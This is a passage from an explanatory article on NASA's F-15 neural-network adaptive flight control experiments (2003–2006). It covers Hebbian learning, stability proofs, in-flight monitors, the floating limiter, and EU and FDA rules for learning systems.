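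*Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes the three components that supplied these numbers. A pretrained network, fixed after learning from wind-tunnel data on the ground, gave 26 derivatives for the current flight conditions. An estimator recalculated 13 of them by comparing the aircraft's motion over the last 10 seconds with the movements of its control surfaces. A dynamic cell structure network stored the differences between the two sets of values as corrections. The plan was to add each correction to the pretrained value and pass the total to the controller.

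The system needed the third component because the estimator had no long-term memory and worked only when the aircraft was manoeuvring enough to reveal its dynamics. The network learned only from estimates that passed tests of their likely error, the amount of motion and the persistence of the result. The rest of the time, it recalled its stored corrections.

Each node in a dynamic cell structure stores corrections for one region of flight conditions, and links join neighbouring nodes. In the standard algorithm, every measurement activates the two nodes closest to it. A Hebbian rule sets the link between them to full strength, because they are active together, and weakens the closest node's other links. A Kohonen rule then moves the closest node towards the measurement, and its linked neighbours by a smaller amount.

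In a simple example, node A is at Mach 0.70 (70% of the speed of sound) with a correction of 0.0010, and node B is at Mach 0.90 with a correction of 0.0030. A measurement at Mach 0.74 gives a correction of 0.0020. The Hebbian rule strengthens the link between A and B. If the Kohonen rule moves the closest node 10% of the way to the measurement and its neighbours 1%, A moves to Mach 0.704 with a correction of 0.0011, while B moves only to Mach 0.898 with a correction of 0.00299. NASA's version also scaled these steps according to the network's error.

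The Hebbian rule therefore determines which nodes are neighbours, while the corrections come from the estimator through the Kohonen rule. Hageman and colleagues do not report a run with the links disabled, so it is unclear how much the Hebbian rule contributed to the network's performance.

### A known error left in place

The pretrained network and the controller had flown in 1999 without any online learning. Pilots found that the aircraft followed roll commands well but pitch commands less well. After those flights, the team realised that the pretrained network had learned from data for rectangular engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones.

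When the project resumed in 2001, the team chose not to retrain the network. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, calls this a "built-in" experiment, because the estimator and the learning network now had a real error to find. The design helps testers because they know roughly where the correction should appear. But the team had no independent true value for the aircraft in flight, so it was easier to show that the system detected an error than that it measured the error correctly.

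A simulator provides the true value. Hageman and colleagues changed C_mα in a simulated F-15 by an amount that depended on speed. A pilot then accelerated with frequent stick movements and decelerated smoothly. The network received its first valid estimate after four seconds, and its total quickly moved close to the true value. During the deceleration there was too little motion for the estimator to use, but the network still produced the right correction from what it had learned earlier at the same speeds. It ended the run with 19 nodes and 68 links.

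The researchers also connected the learned corrections to the simulated controller. With C_mα changed and learning off, the aircraft's pitch rate differed significantly from the command. After the pilot switched learning on and made one set of pitch, roll and yaw movements, the aircraft followed the next pitch command closely. This comparison is good evidence that the learning system as a whole caused the improvement, but it doesn't separate the estimator's contribution from the network's.

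### Replaying a flight with learning on and off

In early 2003, the F-15 made flights to collect data for the learning software, which was not yet on board. Hageman and colleagues ran one recording through the network twice, first with learning on and then with learning off. The network grew to 22 nodes and 70 links in the first pass. The second pass tested whether the network could recall the corrections from the flight conditions alone.

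The aircraft's speed and altitude kept changing and never returned to earlier values, so the first pass couldn't show whether the network remembered what it had learned. The network could have matched each new estimate by adjusting to it at once, without retaining anything for later. Repeating the data with the network frozen tests its memory because it can no longer adjust.

The replay was a limited test because it used the data on which the network had just learned, so it measured recall rather than performance on a new flight. It was also not a control run with learning off from the start, which Diehl and Cook's classifier lacked. Hageman and colleagues graph the result without reporting an error, and note that the network missed two parts of the flight for which the estimator produced no valid data.

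The estimates were also harder to judge than they had been in the simulator. Hageman and colleagues took the close match between the estimator and the pretrained network as a sign that the estimator worked. This is weak evidence, because the pretrained network was the component they suspected of being wrong.

### The flights of summer 2003

The learning network was on board by the summer, but the team did not let it affect the controls. The aircraft recorded the learned corrections and sent them to the ground while the controller used only the pretrained values. Engineers could therefore examine what the network learned without risking the aircraft.

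Williams-Hayes analysed a 15-second automatic manoeuvre, flown at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, that moved the control surfaces at different frequencies so that the estimator could separate their effects. The network's total matched the pretrained value until the first valid estimate arrived after about four seconds. It then followed the estimates, smoothing out some of their variation. The table shows the estimator's average corrections from two such manoeuvres.

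| Derivative | First manoeuvre | Second manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment, angle of attack (C_mα) | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment, stabilator position | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force, angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force, stabilator position | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The stabilators are the movable horizontal tail surfaces. The two pitching-moment corrections were consistent, and the one for C_mα was more than 50% of the pretrained value. One would hope to see this if the nozzles had mainly affected pitch. The force corrections were much less consistent, and the last one halved between manoeuvres.

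To check the corrections, Williams-Hayes put them into a simulation and compared its predictions with data from a flight in which the pilot moved the stick at a range of frequencies. The corrected simulation matched the flight data more closely overall. Two standard methods also predicted better handling, one by more than two points on the Cooper–Harper scale, on which test pilots rate an aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

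These predictions used the estimator's averages, not the values stored in the Hebbian network, so they would have come out the same if the network had stored nothing. They support the estimator and the idea of correcting the controller. The direct flight evidence about the network is that it followed valid estimates and smoothed them.

### A proof for data that stay the same

The flights covered only a few conditions, so researchers at West Virginia University looked for a more general guarantee that the network's learning would settle. They used a Lyapunov function, mentioned earlier as a quantity that keeps falling as a system learns. The full definition has three parts, which Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues set out in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (V&V stands for verification and validation). Near a chosen solution, a function V of the system's state must

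- equal zero at the solution
- be positive everywhere else
- never increase as the system changes.

A system with such a function stays near the solution if it starts close enough. If V always decreases except at the solution, the system also approaches the solution, which is called asymptotic stability. Global asymptotic stability means the system approaches the solution from any starting point.

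Suppose, for example, that the Kohonen rule moves a single node 10% of the way towards a fixed measurement at each step, and let V be the squared distance between them. Each step reduces the distance to 90% of its previous value and V to 81%. V falls below 0.01 after 22 steps if the node starts at a distance of 1, and after 29 steps if it starts at a distance of 2.

In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) derives proofs of this kind for the dynamic cell structure and two other types of network. The proofs guarantee that learning converges within a limited time if the data do not vary. The sign-reversed rule discussed earlier has no such guarantee, because it could move away from a correct solution even with a fixed target.

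The condition matters because V measures the distance to the data. If the measurement in the example suddenly moves by 1 after the node has reached it, V jumps from 0 to 1 before falling again, and a Lyapunov function must not increase. If the measurement keeps moving by the same amount at every step, the node never catches up and ends up behind by about ten times that amount. The learning rule has not changed in either case, but the proof no longer applies.

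An aircraft's data change most when something breaks, which is when the learning network is most needed and the proof is weakest. Yerramalla therefore developed monitors for changing data and a method that predicts, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to settle again.

### Monitoring the network as it learns

Liu and colleagues placed monitors at different points in the system. A novelty detector checks the data going into the network. It learns from normal flight alone, because nobody can list every possible failure, and draws the smallest sphere that contains the normal data. A new measurement z counts as novel if

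‖z − a‖² > R²

where a is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius.

Checking all the measurements together can reveal unusual combinations. If the boundary for two measurements is a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the point (0.9, 0.9) is novel because it is about 1.27 from the centre, even though 0.9 would be normal for either measurement alone. Normal flight data rarely form a sphere, so the detector first transforms them, which means the boundary can be irregular in terms of the original measurements.

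The stability monitors examine the network itself. Liu and colleagues built four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which compare distances within the network with distances in the data and cover both the Hebbian and the Kohonen rule. They expected these functions to rise when the data changed, so a rise did not mean that the rule was faulty, and a monitor had to show whether the functions fell again.

They tested both kinds of monitor in an F-15 simulator. The novelty detector first learned from 800 measurements, representing 40 seconds of normal flight. In each of two tests, a failure occurred five seconds into a ten-second flight. One failure locked the left stabilator at 3 degrees, and the other removed half of the right aileron, a wing surface that controls roll.

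| Monitor | Locked stabilator | Half of aileron missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Novelty rose after the failure | Novelty rose further |
| Stability monitors | Spiked, then approached zero within about 2.5 seconds | Spiked, then took longer to fall |

The monitors clearly detected both simulated failures, but two are too few to estimate how often the monitors would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues take the return towards zero as a sign that the network had adapted to the failure. The functions measure only how well the network represents its recent data, so the return does not show that the network's corrections would have made the damaged aircraft easier to fly.

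Using the novelty detector to filter out unusual data protects the network from a faulty sensor, but it also blocks the unusual data that follow real damage, which the network has to learn from. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) uses the size and duration of the novelty to distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting failure. Measuring the duration takes time, which delays learning after a real failure.

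Stability monitors work well for a network that learns from a new measurement in every control cycle, but they are less effective when the network learns from a stored batch. For batch learning, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses a validity index, which measures confidence in each output. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) reports that the index identified regions where the network had little data or had learned poorly.

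The F-15 itself carried a simpler safety monitor. According to Williams-Hayes, it combined groups of derivatives into check values and compared them with limits stored in a table. A single large violation, or a smaller one that lasted too long, switched the system to a safer mode. The monitor covered the pretrained network, the estimator and the learning network because they ran on a separate computer that lacked the protection the main flight computers had.

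### A different network in 2006

In 2006, NASA let a learning network change the controls in flight, but this network had replaced the Hebbian one. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe it as a sigma-pi network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Each weight changed in proportion to its input times the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired response, with a damping term to limit its growth. This rule is error-driven, and the new system did not estimate derivatives.

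The results are therefore not evidence about Hebbian learning, but they show how hard it is to evaluate a controller that learns. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while the software froze the left stabilator. The table gives their Cooper–Harper ratings for precise position-keeping, where lower is better. Both rated the undamaged aircraft 2.

| Frozen position | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
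|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations sustained by the pilot's own corrections. Pilot B's ratings of 7 reflect this problem.

Pilot A's first two ratings were for the same failure with learning off, on different days, and the second was better. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attribute the improvement to the pilot's growing familiarity with the failure. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, credit the network with a marked improvement, but they compare it with the first rating. The network showed no improvement over the second rating, which is the better comparison.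 The planned test sequence also put the flight with learning off before the one with learning on, so practice could make the network look better than it was. Alternating the order would have reduced this problem.

Engineers traced the roll oscillation by putting the weights from the flight into a simplified model and changing them one at a time. Most of the unusual roll response came from a single weight that fed roll commands into pitch control. Setting it to zero made the roll response more normal but increased the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways. Changing a different weight from −0.15 to −0.5 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback.

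Dead zones had kept the network from making this second change. These were ranges of error within which it did not learn, and the designers had included them so that it would not react to small errors. They had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors in moderately aggressive simulated flying. The errors during the roll oscillation were smaller than that, so the network did not learn from them.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulated fault in which the network suddenly commanded an extreme pitch movement. A monitor with fixed limits switched the network off at 6 g, six times the normal pull of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the fixed limit on sideways acceleration never triggered.

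The engineers replaced this protection with a "floating limiter", which allows rapid changes only within a window that slowly follows the command. Suppose the window is centred on a command of 0, extends 50 units either side, and can move by 60 units per second. If the network's command suddenly jumps to 300, the limiter passes on 50, and then at most 6 more over the next tenth of a second. If the command stays at the edge of the window, the limiter stops the network from learning and then disconnects it.

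With the floating limiter, the same pitch fault peaked at about 2.3 g. In simulations with a damaged aircraft, the limiter also kept loads on the forward fuselage well below 80% of the design limit. Without it, they exceeded 200% in one case. Because the limit was strict, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network during legitimate manoeuvres.

### Safe limits and correct learning

The floating limiter restricts how fast the command can change, whatever weights the network has learned. This makes it useful for a learning system that nobody can verify in full, but a bad correction can still get through if it changes slowly.

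The same is true of the monitors for the Hebbian network. Their limits had to allow a correction of more than 50% to C_mα, since that was apparently the right one, so they might also allow a wrong correction of similar size.

The estimator could cause a wrong correction even if every component worked as designed. It took 13 derivatives from the pretrained network, including those for the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that moved automatically with the angle of attack. Suppose the true effect on pitching moment is −0.010 per degree of angle of attack and 0.004 per degree of canard movement. If the canards move by −0.5 degrees for each degree of angle of attack, the total effect is −0.012 per degree of angle of attack.

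Now suppose the pretrained network gives the canard effect as 0.002. The estimator must match the same total, so it calculates the angle-of-attack effect as −0.011. The estimates are consistent and their total is correct. The learning network converges on −0.011, its Lyapunov-like functions fall to zero, and the value is well within any reasonable limits. But if the canards jam, the true total becomes −0.010 while the controller still uses −0.011.

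Hageman and colleagues recognised this dependence and accepted it because the control surfaces normally move together. To detect the error, a tester would have to move the canards separately or compare the stored values with independent measurements. The automatic manoeuvre did move surfaces separately, but the onboard estimator still took the canard values from the pretrained network.

The F-15 project therefore gave fairly good evidence that engineers can limit the harm a learning network does, and weaker evidence that the Hebbian network learned the right corrections. The project did not isolate the Hebbian rule's contribution, and neither Williams-Hayes nor the later NASA reports describe a flight in which that network influenced the controls.

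### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have mostly found it easier to approve a frozen network. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only systems that finish learning before approval. It would cover a frozen copy of the F-15's network, but not one that kept learning in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

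Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. If such a system keeps learning after it goes on sale or into service, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect its future inputs.

A flight controller can have a similar loop, because its corrections change how the aircraft moves and the estimator learns from that movement. If the corrections make the flight smoother, the estimator may have too little motion to detect a later error. However, Article 15 would not apply directly to a civil aircraft, because the Act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law. The Act also excludes purely military systems.

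Article 43 of the Act also allows a provider to specify in advance how a learning system may change. Changes within those limits do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for others.

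The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

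The plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between devices. For a device that learns by a local rule, the plan could limit how far the weights may move and state which tests the device must pass before using the new weights. This would work best if the device learned in batches on a separate copy of its weights, so that it could test each batch of changes before using it. A chip that changes its working weights at every spike, like those in the previous section, would be using each change before anyone could test it.
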